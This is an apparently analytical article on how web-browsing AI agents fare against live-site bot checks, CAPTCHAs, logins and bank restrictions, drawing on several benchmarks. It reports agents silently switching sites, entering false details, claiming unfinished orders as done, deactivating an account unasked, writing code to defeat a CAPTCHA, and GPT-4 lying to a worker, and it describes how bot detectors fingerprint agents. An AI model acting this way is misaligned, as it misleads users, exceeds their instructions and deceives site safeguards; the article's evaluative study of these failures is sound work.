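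Access controls were also a prominent obstacle in the tasks that no agent solved. Zhang and colleagues inspected a subset of these tasks and found that bot checks blocked agents on sites such as Indeed and Sixt. Tasks on Asana and Crunchyroll ended when the site required a code, an email confirmation or billing details.

Other agents changed the task without saying so. Some were told to use Uber Eats but went to DoorDash or SkipTheDishes instead, and one sent a message on another site instead of submitting a rental application on Zillow. A person ordering food for someone else might also switch if the restaurant were closed, but they can ask first. An agent that switches companies without asking may share the user's address and card details with a business the user never chose.

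Some of the passes are worrying too. On Make-A-Wish, a charity's site, Sonnet supplied a phone number that appeared nowhere in Alex Green's details, and the judge still passed the run. On Insurify, a site that compares American car insurance, the form rejected Alex's Toronto postal code, so Qwen 3.5 entered a New York ZIP code instead. It then worked through about forty screens and received quotes. The judge passed this run as well, and Zhang and colleagues present it as a good example of steady form filling. The navigation is impressive, but the quotes are useless to Alex because they are for a car in New York.

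### Soko Glam and DoorDash

In seven of the 26 failures, the agent reached the last stages of a purchase or form but didn't submit it. Zhang and colleagues call this "last-mile hesitation", and their main example is an order for one cleanser and one serum from Soko Glam, a Korean skincare shop.

Sonnet found the right collection, put a $21 cleanser and a $25 serum in the bag, and opened the checkout. It filled in the email address and name, but the run ended while it was typing the street address, less than three minutes after the start. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gap was one of "commitment, not navigation or planning".

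While the agent was filling in the form, the checkout page sent a preliminary request with the street address, city and phone number still blank. This request triggered the interceptor's check, and according to Ecosyste.ms, the interceptor shuts down the agent when that happens. The test software therefore probably mistook the preliminary request for the final one and cut the agent off while it was still entering the address, not hesitating.

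One doubtful case does not explain the other six, and across all eight models many runs reached the final confirmation step without completing it. The count of seven still needs some caution, because developers also build agents to pause before consequential steps, which could produce the same pattern, although here the instructions told the agent to go ahead.

On DoorDash, Sonnet had to order a Big Mac and 20-piece McNuggets with the fastest delivery. It found McDonald's, switched from the breakfast menu to lunch and dinner, and added both items to the cart. It opened the checkout page but never selected the fastest delivery or placed a valid order. The request that the test treated as final lacked the cart's identification number, so it could not have ordered anything.

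Zhang and colleagues count this as a false completion, in which an agent treats an unfinished task as finished. The agent's quoted message described only the contents of the cart, which were correct. The judge objected that the agent had chosen one 20-piece box instead of the two boxes of ten that the person chose in the reference run, but the instructions asked for one box of 20. The agent did fail to place the order, though, and a user who read only "Both items are correct" could easily have thought dinner was on its way. The shop's order confirmation is much better evidence that an order was placed than the agent's message.

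### Do small errors simply add up?

A common explanation for low scores on long tasks is that small errors compound. Suppose an order takes 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 97% of the time, and any mistake ruins the order. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

or 54%. Raising the accuracy of every step to 99% would raise the success rate to 82%.

The calculation assumes that every step is equally risky, and the evidence is against that.

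*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on ten imitation websites that record which items an agent has viewed and what it has done with them. Each of the 1,800 tasks has exactly one right answer, and many include decoys that look the same as the right item in search results and differ only on their own pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 85.3% of the tasks, using 14.3 browser actions on average. If every action carried the same risk of failure, this would imply about 98.9% accuracy per action.

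In the recordings, Sonnet identified the right item in 91.0% of tasks and completed the action in 93.7% of those. It therefore failed about as many tasks at this last stage as it would have over six average actions. Unless the last stage usually takes that many actions, each action there is more likely to fail than one earlier in the task.

Chung and colleagues also compared successful and failed runs of the same task to find where the failed runs first went wrong. For most agents, the most common first mistake was opening the wrong item's page. Agents had different weaknesses. On an imitation question-and-answer site, Claude was 30 points better than OpenAI's agent at using the navigation steps a task needed, but 6.7 points worse at opening items to inspect them.

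Failures on live sites are probably even more concentrated, because a bot check can end a run at a single step. In ClawBench, three models tried to set up a meeting poll on Doodle, a scheduling site. Qwen 3.5 switched to the month view and entered four meeting times without trouble. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash got stuck at the calendar. GPT-5.4 gave up after about a dozen attempts to control the calendar with scripts. Gemini sent the harness invalid commands until it ran out of time, making the same kind of error in 125 of its 163 turns.

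The 68 unsolved tasks are also consistent with this explanation, because a bot check or a verification code at one step blocks short tasks as well as long ones. Compounding errors alone would also make some failures cluster on the same tasks, since long tasks are hard for every model.

If an agent has a 99% chance of completing each of nineteen steps and a 66% chance of completing one other, its overall success rate is also about 54%. Making the nineteen steps perfect would raise that rate only to 66%. To raise it further, the developer would have to fix the remaining step, and if that step is a bot check, the fix may be outside the developer's control.

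Among Sonnet's ClawBench runs that got started, failed runs were also longer, with a median of 120 tool calls compared with 64 for successful ones. Much of this difference is probably due to agents retrying after they are already stuck, so it gives only limited support to the compounding model.

### What ClawBench leaves out

Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks that require a code sent to a phone, a government ID, or a real payment with no safe place to stop it. They also excluded paid subscriptions, and changes to account settings that they could not contain by blocking a single request. These exclusions are sensible for a test that must not cause harm, but they remove many of the tasks with the strictest access controls. A bank transfer or a rental agreement is probably harder to complete than the average ClawBench task.

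Other conditions make the test harder than normal use. Every run starts in a fresh browser with no history, and an agent that needs an account usually has to create one. A user of Claude in Chrome may already be signed in to the shop and have a saved address. Sonnet's five failures at login or sign-up might not have happened in such a browser. The scores therefore apply best to an agent that visits an unfamiliar site as a new customer.

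### Reading compared with writing

Agents showed a similar weakness in state-changing tasks on an earlier benchmark, *Web Bench*, released in 2025. It has 5,750 tasks on 452 of the world's 1,000 most visited sites. Skyvern, which sells a browser agent, built it with another company, Halluminate. They divided the tasks into reading and writing, and counted filling in forms, logging in, downloading files and passing two-factor authentication as writing.

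People checked every result. All the agents did much worse at writing tasks, which change something on a site, than at reading tasks. Their reading scores were close to those on WebVoyager, which consists largely of reading tasks. Anthropic's agent, running Claude Sonnet 3.7, did best at reading and overall, while Skyvern's own agent did best at writing.

That last result deserves some suspicion, because Skyvern helped design the test and supplied browsers for the models without their own. The gap between reading and writing is more believable, because it appeared for every agent, including Skyvern's. But the gap doesn't measure only how hard it is to change things on a site, since the writing tasks include downloading files, which changes nothing there, and either kind of task may require logging in first.

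Skyvern also separated mistakes by the agent from what it calls infrastructure failures, which include blocked sites, CAPTCHAs and refused logins. Some failures involved both. After clicking "Submit", some agents assumed that they had finished and reported the task as complete, although a CAPTCHA had stopped them.

### Changing security and privacy settings

Agents do much better at state-changing tasks when they don't have to log in themselves. *WebSP-Eval* (Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on tasks that protect a user's privacy or account, such as refusing marketing cookies, limiting data sharing and ending old sessions. The 200 test cases cover 28 live sites. Before each test, the researchers' software signs in if necessary and puts the setting in a known starting position.

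Gemini 3 Pro completed 82.5% of the cases when given a plain request, and 84.5% when the request also explained where to find the setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash's completion rate was 16.5 points lower without those directions. A panel of three models judged the runs.

These scores are not directly comparable with ClawBench's, because the models, harnesses and judges differ, and changing one setting usually takes less work than applying for a job. But they show that agents can reliably change things on live sites under favourable conditions. ClawBench's low scores must be partly due to its longer forms and the checks along the way.

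Agents in *WebSP-Eval* had trouble most often with on/off switches. Many of the models failed more than 45% of tasks with switches, and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed half. Agents tended to click a switch even when the setting was already correct, which turned the protection off. *WebSP-Eval* tested switches from both starting positions, so an agent that flipped every switch once without looking would also fail about half the time.

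Mistakes of this kind can be worse than doing nothing. When Ramesh and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to sign out of Pinterest, it deactivated the account. The agent was already signed in, so the login could not prevent the error. Only a further check when the agent tried to deactivate the account could have caught it.

Ramesh and colleagues excluded sites that require two-factor authentication, as well as banks and other services that need a real phone number or social security number. These are often the accounts where a wrong setting would do the most damage.

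## What happens when an agent meets a bot check?

A web agent that meets a bot check may try again, give up, go to another site, tell its user about the block, or let the user take over. Models differ a good deal in which of these they do. A site may also block an agent by mistake, because the signs it uses to catch scrapers and fraudsters also fit an agent buying something for a customer.

### What a site can observe

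Sites have good reasons to filter their visitors. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) cites an estimate that bots produced 51% of all web traffic in 2024. Some bots do useful work, such as indexing pages for search engines. Others copy content in bulk, try stolen passwords or buy up scarce goods for resale.

A request from a data centre's network address is more suspicious than one from a home broadband line. The browser also reveals properties of the machine, such as screen size, fonts, time zone and operating system, which together make up a "fingerprint". Scripts on the page can record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. If these checks are inconclusive, the site can show a CAPTCHA. Language models can now solve these puzzles, according to Wang and colleagues, so CAPTCHAs no longer reliably separate people from machines.

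An agent running on the user's computer has a home IP address and an ordinary browser, so a site can't distinguish it from its user by those two signals. An agent in the cloud usually has a data centre's IP address, as many scrapers do, and its other signals may be inconsistent. ChatGPT Agent, for example, sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac while using the Windows shortcut for pasting text. A fraudster disguising a machine might produce the same kind of mismatch.

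Some agents identify themselves, but many don't. *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks* (Manic, 2026) reports that Muse's web browsing appears as its user's own activity, and that Meta disclosed this only in an engineering post. When an agent doesn't identify itself, site operators have to guess what it is.

### How well detectors recognise agents

Wang and colleagues tested how good such guesses can be by building a website that recorded visitors' fingerprints and behaviour. Fifty-six students and seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude and Browser Use, visited the site to book a flight, shop and post in a forum. The researchers then trained a classifier to identify whether each visitor was a person or an agent, and which agent it was.

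The F1 score measures a classifier's accuracy from 0 to 1 and falls if the classifier misses members of a category or puts outsiders into it. The classifier's F1 score was 0.82 with browser properties alone and above 0.99 with behaviour alone. People typed more slowly and much less evenly than any of the agents, and all the agents scrolled in jumps.

The score was 0.82 mainly because three agents, Atlas, Browser Use and Claude, produced identical fingerprints on the same Mac and were confused with one another, not because a fifth of the agents passed as human. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the students used their own computers and the agents did not. An agent running in a user's own browser could well have the same fingerprint as the user.

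Wang and colleagues also tested Cloudflare's bot detection, which caught one of the seven agents, while their own classifier caught all seven. The comparison favours their classifier because it was trained on the same agents doing the same tasks on the same site, whereas Cloudflare has to judge unfamiliar visitors to many different sites.

A commercial filter also has to avoid blocking customers. Suppose 100 of a shop's 10,000 visitors are agents, and the filter blocks all of them but also 1% of the human visitors. It will block 99 people along with the 100 agents, so nearly half of the visitors it blocks are human.

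When Wang and colleagues combined browser properties with behaviour, their classifier made no mistakes. But the test set contained only about 109 human sessions, and a detector with a 2.7% false-alarm rate would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 109 independent sessions. These sessions were also not independent, since each student did every task three times. All the students were undergraduates, and a shop's customers include people who use screen readers or let a password manager fill in their forms.

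Another weakness of many detectors is that they recognise only two categories, human and bot. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) found that three such detectors missed between 30.0% and 39.1% of AI agents. A fourth caught every agent, but only through coincidental features of the agents' visits, so its success may not last. Adding a third category for agents eliminated the misses.

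Sites could also treat agents as a third category, separate from customers and scrapers. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes that each site publish a file listing what agents may do there. Sites could then admit agents that follow the rules and concentrate on blocking those that don't.

The proposal is based on a guess that many agents would comply, as major search engines do with robots.txt, the file that lists pages a site asks crawlers not to visit. Wang and colleagues note that some AI bots ignore robots.txt, so a site could not rely on such a file alone. The site might also ask agents to sign their requests to prove who runs them, as Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes.

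### The blocks of autumn 2026

Users of several new agents ran into blocks in autumn 2026, and at least some were deliberate. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant in September, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*).

In other cases the cause is unclear. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes an October report by The Verge that users of Muse, Dots, xAI's Grok and an agent from the startup Instinct had all run into blocks on major sites. Some users said Cars.com and Amtrak had worked with their agent and then stopped. The Verge suggested that companies could be quietly blocking agents, but users would see the same thing if a site's filter had begun to mistake the agent for a scraper, which is one of the causes Parvez lists.

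An agreement between two companies does not by itself prevent that mistake. According to the same report, Meta has arranged for Muse to shop at Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy. For this to work, each shop's bot checks still have to recognise Muse. If a retailer agrees to admit an agent but nobody adjusts the security filter, the filter may block the agent just as it would a scraper.

A shop that wants the agent's business can fix a mistaken block once somebody reports it, but a deliberate ban lasts until the shop changes its policy. The agent usually can't tell which kind of block it has hit, which is a good reason for it to tell the user instead of deciding for itself how to respond.

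### What blocked agents do

The most direct comparison of models is *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked people to submit their own web tasks and kept 109 tasks from 98 people. Two models, picked at random from five, attempted each task in the Browser Use harness. The person who had submitted the task then voted for the better attempt, marked each step as right or wrong, and explained the errors.

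DeepSeek R1 came first in the votes, although it was the only one of the five models that could not read screenshots. The ranking deserves little weight because there were only about eleven votes for each of the ten pairings. The comments on individual steps are more useful, and describe several recurring problems, including CAPTCHAs. In one run, an agent looking for a typing game failed a Google CAPTCHA five times in a row.

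Anupam and colleagues then studied CAPTCHAs separately. The travel site Expedia reliably blocked their agents, so they wrote or generated 220 tasks that involved looking something up "on Expedia" and gave them to all five models. They used a separate copy of o4-mini, one of the five, to identify from the records which of 14 responses each agent had tried, such as going to another site or reloading the page.

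| Model | Went to another site | Reloaded the page |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31.8% | 27.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22.7% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.5% | 9.1% |
| o4-mini | 5.0% | 3.6% |

An agent could do both in the same run. All five models date from early 2025, so the percentages are out of date, but the spread between them is striking because the models faced the same tasks and obstacle with the same harness.

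o4-mini seldom left Expedia and instead tried the widest range of ways to reach it. Anupam and colleagues take this as a sign that it is better at getting around CAPTCHAs, but they counted attempts, not successes. The same record could also show that o4-mini was the least willing to accept a refusal.

Claude looked elsewhere much more readily, which respects the site's block but departs from the user's instructions. That departure is a minor fault in a read-only task, such as finding a hotel price, as long as the agent says where the price came from. It is more serious when the agent is about to submit the user's personal details.

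The more recent models tested in ClawBench varied just as much in how they reacted. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite often reached the right site and then went idle at a bot check or another obstacle. On Overleaf, a document editor, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent part of its time writing a program to solve a CAPTCHA instead of working on the document. Other agents decline to attempt the check, as some did in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*.

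### GLM-5 at Zillow

Zhang and colleagues describe one blocked run in detail. The agent, running GLM-5, had to use Zillow, a property site, to find a one-bedroom apartment in downtown Toronto for under $3,500 a month and apply to rent it.

Zillow's home page asked the visitor to press and hold a button to confirm that they were human. The agent tried, but the check remained, and the site did not show it the listings. By turn 19, the agent had written that this was a bot-protection page it could not easily get past. At turn 33, it wrote that the check was "specifically designed to detect and block automated interactions", then tried again.

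Eventually the agent tried "a different rental website", viewit.ca, which had no bot check. It typed "Toronto downtown" into the search box and went idle. The run lasted nearly 12 minutes, and the agent did not apply for any apartments.

By turn 19, the agent understood the obstacle well enough to stop and explain it. Its later attempts had little chance of working, and it knew the check was there to keep out visitors like itself. The test instructions are partly to blame because they told the agent not to ask for confirmation, but they also told it to use Zillow.

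Moving to another site can also affect other people. In the ClawBench run that ended with a message on viewit.ca instead of a Zillow application, the test software was set to block a final request to Zillow. It probably did not catch the message, so a real landlord may have received an enquiry from the fictitious Alex Green.

GPT-5.4 handled its failure at Doodle's calendar better. It reported that it was "blocked from completing this reliably" and offered to switch to a different scheduling site, which left the choice to the user. ClawBench scores both runs as fails.

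### Whether the user hears about the block

Anupam and colleagues counted 14 responses at Expedia, and none was to stop and tell the user. Their evidence on honesty comes from a separate experiment with 80 tasks on the BBC's website, where a privacy notice covered part of the page. They report that R1 "consistently misleads users" about closing the notice. R1 never detected the notice but marked 43 of the 80 tasks as completed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet detected it every time and marked two as completed.

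"Misleads" is too strong for this evidence. R1 worked from the page's text and could not detect anything covering the screen. A notice can hide a headline from a person without removing it from the text, so some of R1's 43 answers may have been right. The experiment also provides little evidence about CAPTCHAs, which often withhold the page entirely.

An agent can only report an obstacle that it has noticed. It may miss a bot challenge that loads with the web's standard success code (HTTP 200) and looks like a real page.

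Even an agent that notices the block may answer from memory, as Han's once did. To inform the user accurately, it has to say that the site blocked it and where its answer came from.

### Should an agent attempt a CAPTCHA at all?

Researchers disagree about whether agents should try to solve CAPTCHAs. *Emergence WebVoyager* calls it "both unrealistic and ethically problematic" to expect agents to get past them on their own. Its rules let a person solve them instead. Testers may also repeat a run that failed because of a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or an outage, but not one that failed because the agent made a mistake.

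Other researchers treat CAPTCHAs as another obstacle a capable agent should handle. ClawBench counts stopping at a CAPTCHA as a failure. Zhang and colleagues list "non-human interaction patterns" among the weaknesses of current agents and call for "robust handling of production-site constraints". Anupam and colleagues present o4-mini's persistence on Expedia as a strength.

It is reasonable to count blocked runs as failures, because a user whose order never arrives isn't helped by the agent's competence. But a benchmark can do this without rewarding attempts to get past the check. It could report blocked runs separately and give credit to an agent that stops promptly and explains why.

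*Emergence WebVoyager* objects to having agents solve CAPTCHAs on two grounds, that it is unrealistic and that it is ethically questionable. The first objection is weaker now that models can solve many of the puzzles. The ethical objection matters more as a result, because whether agents should pass CAPTCHAs made little practical difference while they were unable to.

The best argument for letting agents try to solve CAPTCHAs is that they are acting for a real customer. Sites use CAPTCHAs mainly to prevent large-scale abuse, and the customer could solve the same puzzle in a few seconds. If the site has mistaken a customer's agent for a scraper, solving the puzzle corrects the error and harms nobody.

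The site can't verify any of this, and a scraper's operator could make the same argument. A CAPTCHA tests whether a person is present, so an agent that solves one misleads the site. In a test that OpenAI disclosed in 2023, GPT-4 went further and lied to a worker when seeking help with a CAPTCHA. If agents routinely pass these checks, sites will have a reason to demand logins or proof of identity instead, which would inconvenience human visitors too.

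These objections seem stronger than the case for trying, especially since a handover meets most of the customer's needs. If the user solves the puzzle, the site gets a truthful answer, and one person can't solve puzzles for thousands of sessions at once. A handover is less useful when the user has left an agent working overnight. It also confirms only that a person was present at that moment, so it won't satisfy a site operator who wants no agents at all.

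Cloudflare describes a possible replacement, Private Access Control Tokens, which it announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A site that already knows a customer, for example from past purchases, can vouch for them anonymously by issuing a token, which the customer's agent can present at other sites. Those sites could then check that a real person is behind the visit without requiring that person to be at the keyboard, so an agent could pass without pretending to be human.

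## What do logins, two-factor authentication and identity checks ask of an agent?

Logins and two-factor authentication test whether a visitor has something, such as a password or a phone, and an agent can often pass them if its user shares it. Identity checks require a legal identity, which no agent has, so a person or company must pass them. Neither kind of check shows that the user wants what the agent does next. This is part of the reason several large American financial firms blocked outside agents from customer accounts in late 2026.

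### What a second factor proves

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes rules for logins to government systems. Shops and banks don't have to follow them, but the rules define the terms well. According to NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), authentication establishes that a visitor is "a subscriber who has been previously authenticated", or roughly that the same customer has come back. The visitor shows this by proving possession of one or more secrets (NIST, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*). A password is "something you know", and a phone that receives or generates codes is "something you have".

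A code sent by email proves that the visitor can read a mailbox, so an agent with access to that mailbox can enter the code without a person present. NIST doesn't allow email as a second factor, though it accepts emailed codes for confirming an address or recovering an account. Sites often send password-reset links to the same mailbox, so a user who connects an agent to their email to sort invoices may also be giving it a way into many other accounts.

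A code sent by text message proves that the visitor can read messages sent to a phone number. Someone usually has to read the code on the phone and give it to the agent, unless the messages also appear on the agent's computer. NIST restricts this method. A service that uses it must offer an alternative, and should check for a recent change of SIM card or a transferred number, either of which could mean that someone else is receiving the codes. The code must also expire within 10 minutes, so an agent working overnight will probably have to wait until its user wakes up and requests another.

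An authenticator app generates codes on the phone itself. The app and the site hold the same secret key, and each calculates a short code from the key and either the time or a counter. If the codes match, the visitor presumably has the phone. But a copy of the key produces the same codes, and some password managers store the key alongside the password. An agent with access to such a manager can supply both factors with no person present. The second factor then adds little security, because whoever controls the manager has both.

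With push approval, the site sends a request to the user's phone, and the user taps to accept it. This normally needs a person, but people can approve requests without thinking, so an approval doesn't always mean consent. NIST describes "authentication fatigue" attacks, in which an attacker sends request after request until the user accepts one to make them stop. NIST therefore requires the user to transfer a code between the phone and the device signing in, and doesn't accept choosing the matching number from a short list. An agent that signs in several times a day could encourage the same careless approvals without an attacker. If the user has also given the agent control of the phone, an approval no longer shows that a person was there.

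A passkey is a cryptographic key that stays on the user's device or in a password manager. The site sends a fresh challenge, the device signs it, and the site checks the signature without receiving the key. The user normally unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. A hardware key works similarly, but it is a separate object that the user usually has to touch, so a cloud agent can't use it without the user's help. A passkey stored in a password manager is easier to delegate. Dashlane, a password manager company, said in a statement published by the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, that it is working on letting agents use passkeys without exposing them.

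A passkey also works only on the site it was created for, so a fake copy of the bank's login page can't collect it. NIST classes passwords, text-message codes and authenticator codes as vulnerable to this kind of phishing, and an agent that types them can be fooled just as a person can. A passkey doesn't help if the agent follows a malicious instruction on the real site.

### Possession and intent

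Suppose the parts shop texts a code when the agent signs in to order the washing machine's door seal, and the owner reads it out. The shop then has good evidence that someone with the owner's phone took part in the login, but no evidence that the owner wants two seals instead of one or wants them sent to an old address.

After login, the site gives the browser a session secret so that the customer doesn't have to sign in again on every page. The browser sends that secret with every later action, whether a person or an agent performs it. Gemini 2.5 Flash deactivated the Pinterest account during a valid session.

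Having the phone used to be reasonable evidence that a person intended an action, because the person with the phone was usually the one clicking. Fraudsters were the main exception, and second factors stop many of them. When an agent does the clicking, having the phone is weaker evidence of intent, even if everyone is honest.

A site can narrow the gap by requiring another proof just before a risky step, such as changing the delivery address. This helps most if the request states exactly what the customer is approving and the customer reads it. Some banks already try to achieve this when they ask cardholders to approve payments. A six-digit code alone proves possession at that moment, but doesn't show that the customer approved the new address.

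### Why an agent can't pass an identity check itself

A person opening a bank account typically supplies their name, date of birth, address and an official document, and sometimes a live picture of their face. An agent can enter the details and upload a document its user has provided. The document identifies the user, who becomes the bank's customer and is responsible for what happens in the account. If the bank asks for a live picture, the user has to be present.

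An agent has no passport and can't be a party to a bank's contract. A company can be a customer, but banks usually want to identify the people who own or control it.

In *Beyond the Sum*, Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino (2025) present account and identity requirements as a barrier to agents becoming independent participants in markets. They describe a founder who needs a web address, cloud servers and a payment service for his new business. Each supplier requires him to open an account and verify his identity, and they argue that these steps assume a human operator. Both work for Fewsats, a payments startup that would benefit if agents bought more.

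Their example mixes two kinds of check. Sam "verifies his identity" to the web-address seller with a code sent to his phone, which establishes only that he has the phone. An agent could pass the same check with a number lent by its user. A bank, by contrast, checks identity to find out whom it is dealing with and who is responsible. An account belonging only to an agent would defeat that purpose, so the agent's dependence on a person or company is not a technical fault that better infrastructure should remove.

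However, agents can also carry out identity checks on people. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a system of agents that checked applicants for a consumer credit product. It settled about four in five cases on the same day, whereas manual processing had taken several days. In one of its worst failures, the agents consulted an outdated policy and kept demanding extra verification from customers who no longer needed it.

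The agents in that system also needed their own logins. The company's access software was built for employees with defined duties, and the agents ended up with general service accounts that had far more permissions than their tasks required. American credit law requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, which were hard to trace when several agents had contributed to the outcome. This is the builders' own account of one deployment, but it suggests that even a firm that wants agents inside its systems has trouble fitting them into rules written for people.

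### Ways to let an agent into an account

A user who wants an agent to work in an existing account can share the password, sign in themselves and let the agent continue, or give it a delegated credential. Having a password manager fill in the login is somewhere between sharing the password and delegating a credential.

| Method | What the agent receives | How the user ends access |
|---|---|---|
| Shared password | The password and everything it opens | Change the password and close open sessions |
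| Login filled in by a password manager | A signed-in session, but not the password | Withdraw the manager's permission and close the session |
| Handover at login | A signed-in session, but not the password or code | Sign the agent out |
| Delegated credential | Only the permissions the user granted | Revoke that credential |

Sharing the password is the simplest method and exposes the most. The login looks ordinary, so the site's operator can't easily distinguish a helper with a shared password from a thief with a stolen one. Ending the access is also clumsy, because changing a password affects every person and app that uses it, and on some sites open sessions continue after the change. ThinkAdvisor (2025) reports that in November 2025 Schwab asked some clients who had shared their logins with outside data companies to update their account information, apparently to lock those companies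 out.

Customers who share their passwords can also lose their protection. Schwab's *Security Guarantee* covers losses from unauthorised activity, but it treats anyone to whom a client gives a password or transaction code as authorised. If a client gave an agent a password and it sold the wrong shares, the guarantee would not apply.

A password manager or a handover to the user keeps the model from seeing the password, provided that the harness doesn't record the screen while someone types it. A malicious page then can't trick the model into revealing the password. But the agent still gets access to the whole signed-in account. If a user signs in so that an agent can download a bank statement, the agent can usually also reach the transfer page.

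A delegated credential can give an agent access to a bank account without letting it transfer money. The usual standard is OAuth. The agent's developer sends the user to the bank's own site, where the user signs in and sees the permissions, called scopes, that the developer has requested. If the user agrees, the bank issues the developer a token, a string of characters that works only for those scopes. The bank can cancel the token later without changing the user's password. Schwab describes a version in which clients choose which accounts to share and with which outside companies, and Schwab records their consent.

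How well a token protects a client depends on its scopes. A read-only connection can't move money, but it can reveal a salary, a rent payment or a visit to a clinic, and revoking the token doesn't retrieve data that the agent has already copied. Schwab's guarantee also excludes losses that result from a client authorising an outside app, unless Schwab has partnered with the app. A client who uses a token instead of sharing a password may therefore still bear the loss.

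Banks and budgeting apps have already been through a similar change. The apps used to collect customers' passwords, sign in as the customer and copy the figures from the page, a practice called screen scraping. In 2017 JPMorgan Chase agreed to let customers send account data to Intuit's budgeting and tax software without giving up their passwords (Fortune, *Chase Customers Can Soon Use Mint, TurboTax Without Sharing Their Bank Passwords*, 2017). The bank later said it had moved all outside apps to its own secure interface over five years, American Banker reported.

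### What the financial firms have blocked

JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on 13 October 2026 that the bank would not let outside agents operate in customer accounts. A spokeswoman confirmed that the bank was already blocking agents that act for retail customers (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). Its finance chief gave a narrower account, saying that the bank blocks "some" services that use shared credentials to let agents move money, and that it is working on something safer (EconoTimes, 2026, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*).

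JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* permit agents on the condition that they identify themselves at all times, label their traffic, and answer truthfully if someone tries to establish whether they are human. Muse, whose browsing appears as its user's own, would break the labelling rule. Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee access, because the bank reserves the right to block any agent at its sole discretion. It also makes customers responsible for an agent's errors, even if the agent "exceeds the authority you gave it".

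Schwab blocks agents that try to sign in as clients. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, told a conference on 28 October that the firm might see a particular agent try "30, 40, 50 times" a week. He took the low numbers as a sign that few clients want to hand their finances to an agent. He may be right, but the count covers only the attempts that Schwab detected.

Schwab lets language models connect through channels that it controls. Clients can trade through some of these, but the models can't move money elsewhere. An agent could still lose much of a client's savings on a bad trade.

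Other firms have set similar limits. Citigroup doesn't let outside agents sign in or make transactions, though customers can give certain data services read-only access, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Bank of America is limiting agents until it has worked out who is liable for their payments, and believes a person should approve money leaving an account. It has also told customers not to share their passwords with agents, according to the headline of *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords* (Collins, 2026). Wells Fargo told customers in November that they are responsible for how their agents behave with their money, according to *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026).

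American Express followed on 27 November. It warned customers that an agent signing in with their credentials "may no longer be able to connect", according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes an alternative to borrowed logins for purchases, in which customers link their cards to agents that the company has verified, and those agents pay with a substitute credential.

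It is unclear how much harm agents had done before these restrictions. On 22 October Axios reported that large banks had found outside agents in customer accounts and that some appeared to have exceeded their instructions. According to EconoTimes, Reuters could not immediately verify this, and Morgan Stanley, one of the banks named, said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) calls the activity "unauthorized", but in many cases the customers had authorised the agents by giving them their passwords, even though the bank had not.

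### The customer's reply

Customers can reply that they are entitled to choose who helps them with their money. People already rely on accountants, relatives and budgeting apps, and an agent may be more useful than any of these to someone who struggles with online forms. The customer has agreed to the help and, under JPMorgan's terms, is also responsible for the agent's mistakes.

The banks also have a commercial reason to resist outside agents. Albu reports that American checking accounts pay 0.1% interest on average, while an agent could sweep spare cash into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. On $10,000, even the lower of those rates would earn the customer an extra $320 a year. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost the banks about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings.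 JPMorgan is building its own sweep tool, Smart Cash, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

Banks can have a commercial motive and still have a valid security concern. A bank that accepts shared passwords has to accept logins that look just like theft, and if an attacker tricks an agent into sending money, the bank will probably face a dispute regardless of its terms. Officials quoted in Albu's report think the law may need to clarify how customers authorise agents and who is liable when something goes wrong. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, and they also have to consider the effect on lending, which banks fund with cheap deposits.

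These arguments justify refusing shared passwords much better than they justify refusing every agent. A bank could issue a credential that only moves money between a customer's own accounts, up to a fixed amount, and record each transfer. Robinhood went much further in May, when it announced that customers could connect outside agents to trade shares and make card purchases without approving each transaction. Bank of America considers that approval an essential safeguard. A narrower permission would preserve much of the customer's choice at less risk, and the longer banks go without offering one, the more their restrictions will look like a way to keep deposits from leaving.

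Even then, customers could probably choose only among helpers that the bank had approved. The budgeting apps got reliable access, but they had to negotiate the terms. The data agreement that JPMorganChase renewed in September 2025 with Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, included pricing. A small developer with no such agreement might struggle to get access even with its users' consent.

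### Work on a common standard

The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* says, "There is no consistent way to verify user intent." Sites also can't reliably tell which agent they are dealing with, and users may have to expose their passwords to use an agent. In April 2026 the alliance set up a working group on how agents should sign in. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair it, and the vice-chairs come from Amazon, Google and Okta.

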